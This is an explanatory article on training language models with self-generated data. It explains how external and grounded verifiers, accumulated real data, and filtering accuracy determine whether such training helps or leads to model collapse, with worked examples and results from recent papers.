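# Grounded and ungrounded synthetic data: how an external check decides whether self-generated training data helps

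## The training loop and the kinds of check

Synthetic data are training examples produced by a machine rather than written by people or recorded by instruments. For a language model, a system that learns from text how to continue text, the machine is usually another language model. If it is the same model that will train on the examples, or that model's previous version, the examples are called self-generated data. Such data are cheap and nearly unlimited, but they contain the model's own mistakes. Repeated training on raw model output can lower a model's quality and narrow its variety, an effect called model collapse.

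Few developers train on everything a model writes. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that practitioners often filter the output first, for example with a grammar checker for sentences, human annotators for images, or a second model as judge. These filters rely on very different things. A compiler rejects a broken program regardless of anyone's opinion, whereas a model that grades its own answers relies only on its own judgment. How much of the benefit of self-generated data depends on this difference is an open question, and the relevant experiments all vary parts of one simple loop.

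### Four steps

The model first writes several answers to each question, with some randomness in the choice of words so that the answers differ. A verifier, which can be a program, a person, a model or a procedure, then checks each answer and gives either a score or a simple accept or reject. The developer selects the training data by keeping the accepted answers, removing duplicates, and perhaps limiting how many come from any one question. Finally, the developer retrains the model on the selected answers, and the new version can start the next round.

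Yi and colleagues call this loop generate, verify, retrain. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, describe a longer cycle that also includes refining answers during use and evaluating the model throughout, but its training follows the same steps. The loop predates the current interest in it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several methods from 2022 to 2024 that differ mainly in the check. STaR keeps a chain of reasoning if its final answer is correct. Constitutional AI keeps text that follows written principles. Other methods keep the answer most samples agree on or use the model as the judge.

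### One question, two uses of the verdict

A shop orders 17 boxes of 24 pencils and sends back 9 pencils. How many does it keep? Suppose the model writes eight answers to this school arithmetic question. Two end in the correct number, 399. Five end in 389 because the model calculated 17 × 24 as 398 instead of 408, and one ends in 417 because the model added the 9 instead of subtracting it. A program compares each final number with an answer key and gives a 1 to the two correct answers and a 0 to the other six.

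The simplest use of these verdicts is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The developer keeps the two correct answers, including their reasoning, discards the other six, and trains the model to make the kept text more probable. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) gives the quantity to minimise as the average of −log π(y | x) over the accepted answers y, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y for question x. The six rejected answers are not used in training, so the model gets no signal that 398 is the wrong product.

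Keeping only the answers that pass the check makes the data lean towards what the model could already do. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, drew 192 answers from a small model to each of 100 counting problems, about a third of them hard for that model. Of the 7,961 answers that passed the check, 595 came from the hard problems, and five problems contributed nothing because the model never solved them.

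Reinforcement learning puts the same verdicts to a different use. Each complete answer, here called a rollout, earns a reward, and training shifts the model towards behaviour that earns more. When the reward comes from passing a check, the method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A common algorithm for it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each rollout with the other rollouts on the same question:

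advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

For the pencils, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. The update makes the two correct answers more probable and the six wrong ones less probable, and a clipping rule discourages large changes. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all eight had been correct, or all eight wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question. After the update, the model writes new answers and the process repeats.

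Fine-tuning on correct answers and GRPO are closely related in theory. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) derives the former as an approximation to a policy-gradient update, the family of methods to which GRPO belongs, by assuming that right and wrong solutions differ only at the steps containing the error. Chaudhry compared the two in practice, using the same problems and verifier for both. The model started at 67.3% on held-out problems. Fine-tuning on problems that the starting model solved some of the time left it at 66.9%, while GRPO on the same problems raised it to 77.8%. On two other problem sets, where both procedures also drew the same number of samples, GRPO led by 8.4 and 9.2 points, even though only fine-tuning had its settings tuned, in a 27-run search. Fresh samples explain some of the gap. Three rounds of fine-tuning, with new answers from the updated model each time, recovered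 3.2 of the 10.9 points. Much of the rest probably comes from the rejected answers, which only GRPO learns from, but the experiment does not isolate their effect. It also covers only one family of synthetic problems and one model of four billion parameters, with three runs per condition.

Chaudhry's control runs are more informative about the role of the check because they used the same GRPO recipe on the same problems and changed only what earned the reward. Rewarding correct answers brought the model to 78.7%. Rewarding any final answer, right or wrong, gave 63.7%, and rewarding by coin flip gave 47.7%, both below the starting point. These are single runs, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but the 31-point gap between rewarding correct answers and rewarding at random is hard to attribute to chance.

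Either procedure can take its verdict from any source, and the arithmetic above is the same whether the ones and zeros come from a calculator or a guess. *DeepSeekMath* took its rewards from a separate trained model, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes rejection sampling with a reward model as the standard filter.

### Grounded, ungrounded and external

A check is grounded if something other than a model's opinion settles it: a program run, a formal rule, a document or a measured result. It is ungrounded if the trained model's own judgement, confidence or agreement with itself settles it. In doubtful cases, it helps to ask whether the verdict would change if the facts were different but every model stayed the same. Suppose a model correctly writes that a bridge opened in 1932. If the bridge had opened in 1934, a check against the city's records would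 reject the claim instead of accepting it. The result of a vote among the model's own samples would not change, because the same model would produce them.

This form of the test is hard to apply to arithmetic, since 17 × 24 could not have been anything but 408. It works better to ask whether the check would still catch a mistake that every model involved had made. In the pencil example, most of the samples do share a mistake, 389, which the answer key rejects but a majority vote accepts. If the votes are used as rewards in the GRPO formula, each of the five answers of 389 gets an advantage of +0.77, while each of the two correct answers gets −1.29. Training then pushes the model away from the right answer, using the same formula that pushed it toward that answer when the answer key set the rewards.

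A verifier is external if it is anything other than the model being trained, whether or not its check is grounded. A compiler is an external verifier with a grounded check. A stronger model is also external, but its check is ungrounded, because its verdict would stay the same if the facts changed and the model didn't.

| Check | What fixes the verdict | External or grounded? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Formal rules, applied to each step of a proof | Both |
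| Program run | What the code does when a computer executes it on a set of tests | Both |
| Answer key | A match with a stored answer | Both, if the key itself came from a grounded source |
| Document | A match with what a text states | Both, if a fixed rule does the comparing |
| Measured outcome | A game result, an instrument reading, the state of a system after an action | Both |
| Human | A person's judgement | External; grounded if the person looks at the facts |
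| Stronger model | That model's opinion | External only |
| Separate reward model | A score from a model that learned from earlier judgements, often human ones | External only |
| The model's own judgement | The trained model's reply when asked whether an answer is right | Neither |
| Majority vote | The most frequent answer among the model's samples | Neither |
| Confidence | The probabilities that the model gives to its own words | Neither |

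Several rows need qualification. An answer key is only as grounded as its source, so a key written by a model just records that model's opinion. A person's verdict is grounded if they rerun the experiment, but if they judge by how plausible an answer sounds, it is an outside opinion, unless the model is meant to learn to predict people's reactions. The reward model is perhaps the most misleading case because it is trained on real human judgements, but after training its scores depend on its own parameters, not on what those people would say about a new answer.

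The grounded rows have limits too. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey that sorts rewards by the evidence behind them. People write the tests that a program must pass, and they can leave things out. Lean, a widely used proof checker, can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the problem posed in English. Yang, Fu and colleagues also warn that using a tool does not make a reward grounded. Some systems run Python while they reason, which changes what the model has to work with, but the reward still comes from comparing the model's answer with a stored one.

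A check is grounded if its verdict can follow the facts even when the models are wrong about them. A grounded check can still be inaccurate, and a strong model may well give better verdicts than a suite of three tests.

### Why the boundary is disputed

Researchers draw the line in different places, partly because they have different concerns. Yang, Xerri and colleagues focus on automation, so their definition of "self-improvement" may include teacher models, verifiers and reward models, provided that no person has to intervene once the loop is running. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) divides feedback into extrinsic, which draws on knowledge sources, tools or evaluation metrics, and intrinsic, which comes from the model alone. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) uses intrinsic feedback, because the model filters its own solutions by answering a series of verification prompts, with no answer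 key, teacher or tool.

Yi and colleagues count anything outside the model in training as external, and their verifier is "a human or a better model". Their theory shows that such a verifier can be external without providing a grounded check. In the theory, a model estimates unknown true coefficients θ*, and the verifier has a belief θc about them that may be inaccurate. The verifier accepts a data point (x, y) when |y − xᵀθc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc, where r sets how strict it is and σc allows for noise. This rule does not include θ*. Yi and colleagues do assume that θ* lies within distance r of θc, so the verifier brings real information. But if θ* changed slightly and θc stayed the same, the verdict on any given data point would be the same. Accordingly, in their analysis, long retraining settles on the verifier's belief.

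Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, apply the word "grounded" to self-play, training in which one model both sets tasks and solves them. In SPICE, the model reads a document and writes a question with an answer taken from the text. It then tries to answer the question without the document, and a fixed rule compares the two answers. Liu and colleagues count this as grounded, along with an earlier system, Absolute Zero, that runs its tasks through Python. They treat R-Zero, in which the model invents questions with no outside source, as ungrounded. That division fits the working test fairly well. Changing the document in SPICE will usually change the verdict, but the same model extracts the reference answer, so if it misreads the document, the misreading becomes the answer key, and the check will not detect errors the model makes consistently.

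The hardest case comes from He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*. They call a reward intrinsic if it derives from the model's confidence or from agreement among its samples. Their external rewards come either from unlabelled text or from tasks in which checking an answer is much easier than finding one. They argue that external rewards have the advantage of independence, since a compiler does not become a weaker verifier as the model improves. But in their own experiment with external rewards, the model in training is prompted to judge its own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They count this reward as external because checking a sum is much easier than finding the right combination.

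By the working test, this check is neither external nor grounded, because the verdict still comes from the model and, unlike a calculator's, can change with the wording of the prompt. The verdict is more likely to be right when the task is easy, which may be enough for a small puzzle. But the experiment shouldn't count as evidence for outside checks, because the model checked its own answers.

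## Training on self-generated data with no check

Without a verifier, each version of the model trains on everything the previous version wrote, including its mistakes. Sampling and refitting also add new errors, so quality can fall even if the first model was perfect.

### How errors build up

Rare cases are the easiest to lose. Suppose one sentence in every 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and a perfect model reproduces that frequency. A sample of 1,000 sentences from the model will miss the disease with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the next model copies the frequencies in a sample that misses the disease, it will never mention the disease. Language models generalise, so their losses are less complete, but they still learn little about things their data leave out.

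Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this statistical approximation error and consider it the main cause of collapse. They add two other sources of error that larger samples don't remove. The model may be unable to represent the data, just as a single bell curve can't match data with two peaks, and the training procedure may miss the best fit even when the model could represent it. Errors from each round of training carry over to the next.

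The normal distribution shows the process in numbers. Draw n samples from a normal distribution with variance σ², fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood (choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable), then draw n samples from the new distribution and repeat. The fitted variance is

σ̂² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the mean of the samples. Because x̄ sits closer to the samples than the true mean does, this estimate is slightly too low on average, with an expected value of σ²(n − 1)/n. After t rounds, the expected variance is σ²((n − 1)/n)ᵗ. With n = 100, each round removes 1% of the expected variance, and about 37% remains after 100 rounds.

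The median run keeps only about 13% of the original variance, which is below the average because a few runs with unusually large variance pull the average up. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias and holds the expected variance constant, but the median still falls to about 36%. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this corrected estimator, the variance eventually shrinks to zero with probability 1. The mean also drifts, and after 100 rounds with the corrected estimator, its expected squared distance from the true mean equals the original variance. *ForTIFAI* (2025) adds random noise to the estimates to illustrate how a worse fitting procedure speeds up both the loss of variance and the drift.

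Shumailov and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, also tested a language model, Meta's OPT-125m (125 million parameters), which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. They then had the model write a continuation of each training passage, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. Performance on real articles got worse over the generations. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data each round, the decline was minor.

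The models generated text by beam search, which probably made the narrowing worse. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so unusual text was less likely to enter the data. The researchers also tried penalising repetition, but the resulting models performed even worse.

### Keeping the old data

In the harsher version of that experiment, each new batch of text replaced the old one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if the batches accumulate alongside the original data. Their theory uses linear regression with d inputs, T examples per round and noise variance σ². The first model's expected error is c = σ²d/(T − d − 1), and the error of the n-th model is

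replacing: c × n

accumulating: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds c × π²/6, or about 1.64c

The error is bounded because each new batch affects the fit less than the one before. The i-th batch makes up 1/i of the data when it arrives, so the effect of its noise on the fitted coefficients is proportional to 1/i, and the squared error it adds is proportional to 1/i².

Accumulating data also gives later models more to train on, which could help by itself. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore added a control in which each model trains only on its predecessor's output, but the amount of output grows to match the accumulated data. They ran all three versions on small language models trained from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The table gives results for a model with nine million parameters, whose test loss (lower is better) was 1.82 after training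 on the original stories.

| Training data for the next model | Error of the 100th model in the linear theory, as a multiple of the first model's | Test loss of the fourth language model |
|---|---|---|
| Latest output only, fixed amount | 100 | 2.39 |
| Latest output only, growing amount | 5.2 | 2.18 |
| Original data plus all output so far | 1.6 | 1.74 |

More data explains only part of the difference, so the original stories do matter. But in the linear theory, the first model is always the best one, and accumulation only limits how much worse its successors get. The fourth model trained for more steps, which may explain why the loss fell from 1.82 to 1.74. In a test with a fifth of the stories, repeating the original data helped more than adding self-generated stories. Three passes over the original data reduced the loss from 2.56 to 1.99, while one pass over the data accumulated over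 four rounds reduced it only to 2.28. In an image model trained on faces, the error still rose slowly with accumulation, and details such as glasses appeared less often.

The "real" data in the language experiment were synthetic too, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories. They kept the loop stable because they came from outside it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) generalises this to networks of models that learn from each other. In its analysis, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing, as long as all its information comes from stable sources.

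### What counts as collapse

Whether accumulation avoids collapse depends on the definition of collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three require average error to rise at all, to rise catastrophically or to grow without limit. Four concern the shape of the output: shrinking variance, missing rare cases, lost or merged categories, or invented content that the original data would never contain. The last is a change in how quickly additional data reduce error.

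These differences have led researchers to opposite conclusions from the same result. In an experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that collapse had not occurred, because the error had stopped rising. Definitions can also change within one paper. Shumailov and colleagues describe early collapse as the loss of rare cases, but in their theorem about the normal distribution, the error grows without limit because the mean drifts.

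Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the alarming forecasts of collapse rest on unrealistic assumptions. Existing text stays on the internet after a model is trained, so new synthetic text adds to it rather than replacing it. Total collapse may also be extremely slow. In a simple model that copies frequencies, the expected number of rounds before only one outcome remains is proportional to the sample size times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original data. At the scale of public text, reaching that point would take trillions of models. Schaeffer and colleagues still expect rare cases to disappear, but they don't know how many or how fast.

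This argument is persuasive for pretraining, a model's initial training on a huge body of text, which is the setting Schaeffer and colleagues chose. It is weaker for a deliberate self-training loop, where the developer decides what to keep and may well train on only the newest batch. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also challenges the focus on average error. It argues that a definition of collapse should describe what happens in a single sequence of models, since it is impractical for developers to run many and average them. In the normal-distribution example, 37% of the variance survives on average across sequences, but only about 13% survives in a typical single sequence.

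### Three rounds with OLMo-2

Most of these experiments used tiny models, while many reports of successful self-improvement used capable ones. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tried unchecked training on OLMo-2, a family of open models whose pretraining text is public. They used versions with seven and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the current model wrote one billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then continued its pretraining on them. The researchers measured the average score on six standard benchmarks and the perplexity on the original pretraining text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. These are the results when the model wrote with no prompt:

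| Model and measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, average score | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7B, perplexity | 11.04 | 11.34 | 11.65 | 11.84 |
| 13B, average score | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13B, perplexity | 9.61 | 9.32 | 9.96 | 10.24 |

Starting each text with 3 or 64 tokens from the pretraining data didn't prevent the decline. The final averages were 58.4 and 59.0 for the smaller model, and 63.1 and 63.6 for the larger one.

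Nakamura and colleagues also tested a filter based on the model's own perplexity. They had the 7B model generate three times as much text as needed, sorted the passages into thirds by the probability the model assigned them, and trained the model on one of the thirds. After one round, the average was 59.8 with the most probable third, 59.9 with the middle third and 59.5 with the least probable, compared with 59.5 for unfiltered text and 59.9 before training. The filter may have avoided some damage, but it produced no gain over the starting model. Perplexity on the original text was slightly worse with every filter than without one. This check is ungrounded because a false statement passes as easily as a true one if the model assigns them the same probability. One round with such a simple filter doesn't rule out that other confidence-based methods could help, and some of those methods are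 supported by proofs.

Nakamura and colleagues tried to find out why scores fell by measuring how similar the generated passages were to each other, but found no consistent link between variety and benchmark scores. They then had GPT-4o compare the generated text with the original pretraining text. When the 7B model generated text without a prompt, GPT-4o chose the original in 86% of comparisons in round one and 98% in round three. They conclude that poor text quality was a major cause of the decline. The evidence of poor quality comes from GPT-4o's judgments, although the falling benchmark scores are consistent with it.

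The declines are small, at 1.3 and 1.7 points after three rounds, and the results have no margins of error. But across both models and all three kinds of prompt, every average was below the starting score and fell further each round. The perplexity results are less clear. The 13B model's perplexity improved from 9.61 to 9.32 in round one, contrary to the paper's summary that perplexity stayed the same or worsened. In a separate comparison, the same round made perplexity slightly worse, from 10.50 to 10.60. Since the two comparisons have different starting values, small changes in perplexity don't mean much.

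The control runs, which used real text and the same training settings, also gave uneven results. One billion tokens from the corpus for OLMo-2's second training stage raised the 7B model's average to 60.6. The same amount from its original corpus raised the average by 6.4 points to 66.3, which is hard to explain because the model had already trained on that corpus. For the 13B model, the two corpora gave 65.3 and 65.1, no better than the starting score. Real text still beat self-generated text in every case, but the 13B model might not have improved under these settings with any data.

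Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the self-improvement other researchers report comes from "external intelligence" that people build into the process through prompts, task selection and filters. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the failure of their own simple loop. They didn't test carefully designed prompts or task selection, and the only filter they tried was the perplexity filter, which uses nothing from outside the model. Their experiment is therefore evidence against unchecked training, but it doesn't show that any particular remedy works.

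### Fresh data from outside the loop

Outside information can enter the training loop through an external verifier or new real data. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025 preprint; published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026) examines how little outside information is enough. It studies exponential families, a broad class of simple statistical models that includes the normal and Poisson distributions. When these models are trained by maximum likelihood on only self-generated data, the averages that define them don't tend to return to their true values, because their expected value in the next round is their current value. The averages wander until the samples are all alike in the features the model tracks, and more self-generated data cannot restore the variety. In several of the models studied, adding a single outside data point per round prevents this, however much self-generated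 data is used.

Adding a little real data each round keeps a model's estimate from drifting ever further from the truth, but the self-generated samples add almost no knowledge. Suppose a model estimates the mean of a normal distribution with known variance σ², using 99 of its own samples and one new real sample each round. On average, the real sample moves the estimate 1% of the way back towards the truth, while sampling noise adds a random error with variance σ²/100. These effects balance when the variance of the estimate around the truth is about σ²/2, the same as from averaging two real samples. Using a million self-generated samples instead of 99 weakens both effects together, so the accuracy hardly changes.

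Jangjoo and colleagues find that a prior, a built-in preference for some parameter values, can also prevent collapse, but the resulting stability preserves no knowledge of the original data. Without outside data, the long-run probability of the model's parameters θ is proportional to p₀(θ)², where p₀(θ) is the prior, so it doesn't depend on the data that trained the first model. A prior also doesn't always work. In one Poisson example, the model still collapsed until the researchers added outside data.

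King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) presents one outside data point as enough "in all cases". The preprint qualifies this claim, noting that the effect depends on the model, the prior and the source of the data. The researchers have not yet tested the result on large neural networks, which have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes.

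With a steady supply of real data, a model can keep improving even while it trains on its own output. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, analyse "contaminated recursive training", in which each round adds fresh real data and the latest model's output to everything collected so far. Let α be the real share of each new batch, and suppose that the model's error would shrink at least as fast as n⁻ᵖ if it trained on n real examples alone. After t rounds of mixed training, the error is at most proportional to t^(−min(p, α)), apart from a logarithmic factor when p = α. The error therefore keeps shrinking towards zero for any positive α, whereas in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression theory, with no new real data, it only stays bounded.

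The guarantee can be very weak, though. If p = 0.5, halving the bound takes four times as many rounds when at least half of each batch is real, and 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as many when only 10% is real. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also reports that the safe limit on the share of synthetic data varies by task, so a small share of real data may not be enough for every task.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text for 50 rounds. With no real data after the start, the variety of its output fell almost to zero and its perplexity on unseen articles kept rising. With 10% real data in each round, its output stayed varied and its perplexity kept falling. These results support the theory's general prediction but not its exact rates. The theory doesn't directly cover cross-entropy, the standard training objective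 for language models, and it leaves out any selection of the generated text.

Real data help only as far as they represent what the model should learn. Wang and colleagues show that if every batch of real data has the same bias, training converges to the biased distribution at the same rate. Similarly, in Yi and colleagues' theory, retraining converges to the verifier's belief.

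## What an accept-or-reject decision adds

Filtering changes the mix of right and wrong answers in the training data, and two numbers determine by how much. The true-accept rate is the share of correct examples that the verifier lets through, and the false-accept rate is the share of incorrect ones. Selection multiplies the odds that an example is correct by the ratio between them:

odds after selection = odds before selection × (true-accept rate / false-accept rate)

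Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, so the odds of a correct answer are 40 to 60, or 0.67. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones multiplies those odds by nine, to 6, so 86% of the accepted answers are correct. If the model learns to produce correct answers at that rate and the same verifier filters the next batch, the odds rise to 54, and 98% of the accepted answers are correct.

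A verifier that accepts correct and incorrect answers at the same rate leaves the odds of correctness unchanged and only shrinks the data. A very strict verifier can produce mostly correct data even if it rejects most of the correct answers. For example, one that accepts 30% of the correct answers and 1% of the incorrect ones produces data that are 95% correct, but it keeps only 126 of every 1,000 answers, compared with 420 for the first verifier.

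The 98% figure assumes that the model reproduces the accepted mix and that the verifier's two rates stay the same on the new answers. The second assumption is more doubtful, because the wrong answers that survive the first round are those the verifier missed, and a model trained on them will probably write more like them. In the extreme case, where the new answers are copies of the accepted ones and the verifier is a fixed rule, the verifier accepts everything and the share of correct answers stays at 86%. Further rounds help only to the extent that the verifier can catch mistakes it missed before.

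### Information from outside the loop

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, explain the value of a verifier with the data-processing inequality. This theorem of information theory says that processing data cannot increase the information they carry about their source. Let X be whatever makes answers right or wrong in a task, and let Zₜ be the model after round t. In a closed loop, the model's output depends only on the model and chance, and the next model depends only on that output and chance. It follows that

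I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. At best, the loop preserves what the model knows about the task. Finite samples and imperfect training usually cause some loss, as in the unfiltered experiments.

If a verifier contributes a signal S, the limit becomes

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ)

The added term is the information that S carries about the task beyond what the model already has. An accept-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit. In the example where 40% of answers are correct and the check accepts 0.9 of correct answers and 0.1 of incorrect ones, each verdict provides about 0.51 bits about whether the answer is correct, and it would provide none if the two rates were equal.

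Li and colleagues require the signal to be stable, so that it doesn't shift with the model. They describe a judge model that trained repeatedly on its own verdicts and accepted fewer and fewer of the same responses, until it rejected nearly all of them. The example comes from unfinished work with no published figures. They also count a frozen judge as an outside signal, which is generous, because a frozen copy of the starting model could stop the loop from drifting but could never take it beyond what the starting model knew.

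Other work reaches similar conclusions. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) adds outside examples once the model can learn nothing more from a closed loop, because further closed training makes the model contract. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that reliable learning requires at least one stage of the loop to be anchored outside the model.

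The inequality proves less than these conclusions may suggest, partly because mutual information differs from accuracy. A binary classifier that always gives the wrong label carries as much information about the right label as a perfect one. Training can therefore make a model more accurate without adding any information, by helping it use what it already has.

The theorem also doesn't account for the computation needed to use information. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and they determine the result of perfect play from any position. In the theorem's sense, anyone who knows the rules already has that information, yet no player can work out the result for most positions. A program that plays millions of games gains no information in this sense, but it becomes a much better player.

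A proof checker's verdicts likewise follow entirely from rules that a model may have seen many times, just as 17 × 24 = 408 follows from the rules of multiplication. Yet five of the eight answers to the pencil question used 398 instead. A verdict that catches this mistake is useful to a learner with finite computation, though a learner with unlimited computation would gain nothing from it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues more generally that more computation can make more of the information in the inputs accessible, up to the total they contain.

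Grounded checks can therefore help in two ways. A document or a measurement can add facts that the model could never have derived, while a proof checker or the rules of a game can make implied truths usable. Ungrounded checks might also help in the second way. The inequality doesn't rule out improvement when a model uses extra computation to compare its own answers, so experiments have to settle whether it improves.

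### How accurate the verifier must be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derived a condition for filtering to work with an imperfect verifier. In their theory, a generator labels examples as one of two classes and gets a share p of the labels wrong. A verifier with true-accept rate φ and false-accept rate ψ filters the labels, and a simple linear classifier trains on the rest. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes as good as any classifier can be if

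p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Above this breakdown point, the model learns the opposite of the right labels. Rearranging the condition gives pψ < (1 − p)φ, so the accepted data must contain more correct labels than incorrect ones. With a verifier that accepts 90% of correct labels and 10% of incorrect ones, training can therefore work even when the generator is wrong almost 90% of the time, while unfiltered training fails once more than half the labels are wrong.

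This sharp switch depends on unlimited data and on errors that behave like random noise, which cancels out in a large enough sample. Yi and colleagues object that a real model's errors come from what it has learned and are more structured than random noise. Results were also less clear-cut in Feng and colleagues' simulations with finite data. With one imperfect verifier, about 10,000 training examples gave better results than a larger number, perhaps because more data reduce random noise but not the verifier's systematic errors.

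The next experiment used a task in which a program can compute the right answer. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, was trained on 200,000 examples to predict the five eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 symmetric matrix, which describe how the matrix stretches space. A prediction counted as correct if its relative error was below 1%. The model's single guess was correct for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates by beam search, at least one was correct for 60.4% of matrices. The candidate to which the model gave the highest probability was correct for only 19.2%, so the model's own confidence did not help select a correct answer.

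Feng and colleagues then trained new models from scratch on the original model's single guesses. Without a filter, the new model was worse than the original even with ten million examples, 50 times as many as the original had trained on. With a filter that kept only correct predictions, accuracy nearly doubled. They also tested filters that kept every correct prediction and some of the incorrect ones. With ten million examples, the new model overtook the original at a breakdown point of about 0.65, where the filter let through about 54% of the wrong predictions.

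By the odds rule, only about a third of the accepted predictions were correct at that point, so the condition that most of the data must be correct doesn't apply to this task. The likely reason is that many wrong predictions were nearly right, whereas a wrong label in a two-class problem is always the opposite of the right one. The original model's guesses were within 2% of the answer for 66.9% of matrices.

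The same data could also help a new model but harm the model that generated it. In a further test with a 2% tolerance, Feng and colleagues trained models on a million generated examples. With data from rejection sampling, a new model reached 72.1%, but the original model fell from about 66% to 61.8%. With data from the 50-candidate search, a new model reached 84.0% and the original reached 74.1%.

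In the summarisation task, there was no exact right answer. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with professionally written summaries. The model then summarised all the articles, and the researchers kept 12.5%, 25% or 50% of its summaries for training a new copy of Llama 2. They compared four ways of choosing:

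| How the summaries were chosen | Result |
|---|---|
| Most word overlap with the human summary | Better than the generator in every setting; with 12.5% kept, better than training on all the human summaries |
| Most probable according to the generator itself | Better than the generator |
| Most probable according to a fine-tuned Llama 3 | About the same as random choice |
| At random | Worse than the generator with the same amount of data; nearly equal with more |

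The model's own selection therefore helped somewhat, even though the check was ungrounded. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to the articles, because the generator had trained on only an eighth of them and selection could favour those that were easier to learn from. New articles alone can't explain the gain, since a model trained on a random selection from the same pool didn't beat the generator. The choice of articles may have mattered more than the quality of the summaries.

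Llama 3's failure is surprising because it wrote better summaries than the generator. Feng and colleagues point out that a verifier's usefulness depends on how its errors relate to the generator's, and that Llama 3's preferences matched Llama 2's output less well. But the researchers measured only the probability Llama 3 assigned to each summary and didn't have it judge accuracy, so the result is weak evidence against using a stronger model as a judge. It does show that a model can be better at a task without being better at selecting data for it.

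### Where repeated filtering leads

A verifier with a mistaken belief can improve a model at first and harm it later. Yi and colleagues show this in their regression model, where the verifier keeps only data points close to what its belief, θc, predicts.

The filter changes the model by rejecting more of its answers on one side than the other. Suppose the model's answers to one question are spread around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier's estimate is 8 and it accepts anything from 5 to 11. It rejects the 16% of answers above 11 and almost none below 5, so the average accepted answer is 9.7. Training on the accepted answers moves the model towards 8, whether the true answer is 8, 9 or 10.

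Yi and colleagues split the expected squared error after one round into three parts:

- Synthetic variance is the noise from training on a finite sample. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n₁, where n₁ is the number of accepted examples for each direction in the data.
- Verification variance is the part of the original model's random error that remains after filtering. It is smaller than before, because the filter pulls different possible starting models towards the same belief.
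- Verification bias is the systematic error from being pulled towards a belief that may be wrong.

A round of filtering helps if the reduction in variance is larger than the added bias. To see how this changes over time, suppose each round moves the model a fifth of the way towards the verifier's belief, and there are enough accepted examples for synthetic variance to be negligible. Set the model's initial expected squared error to 1, and measure the verifier's distance from the truth in units of the model's typical initial error:

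| Verifier's distance from the truth | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.21 | 3.20 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.28 | 2.48 | 4.07 | 12.76 | 16 |

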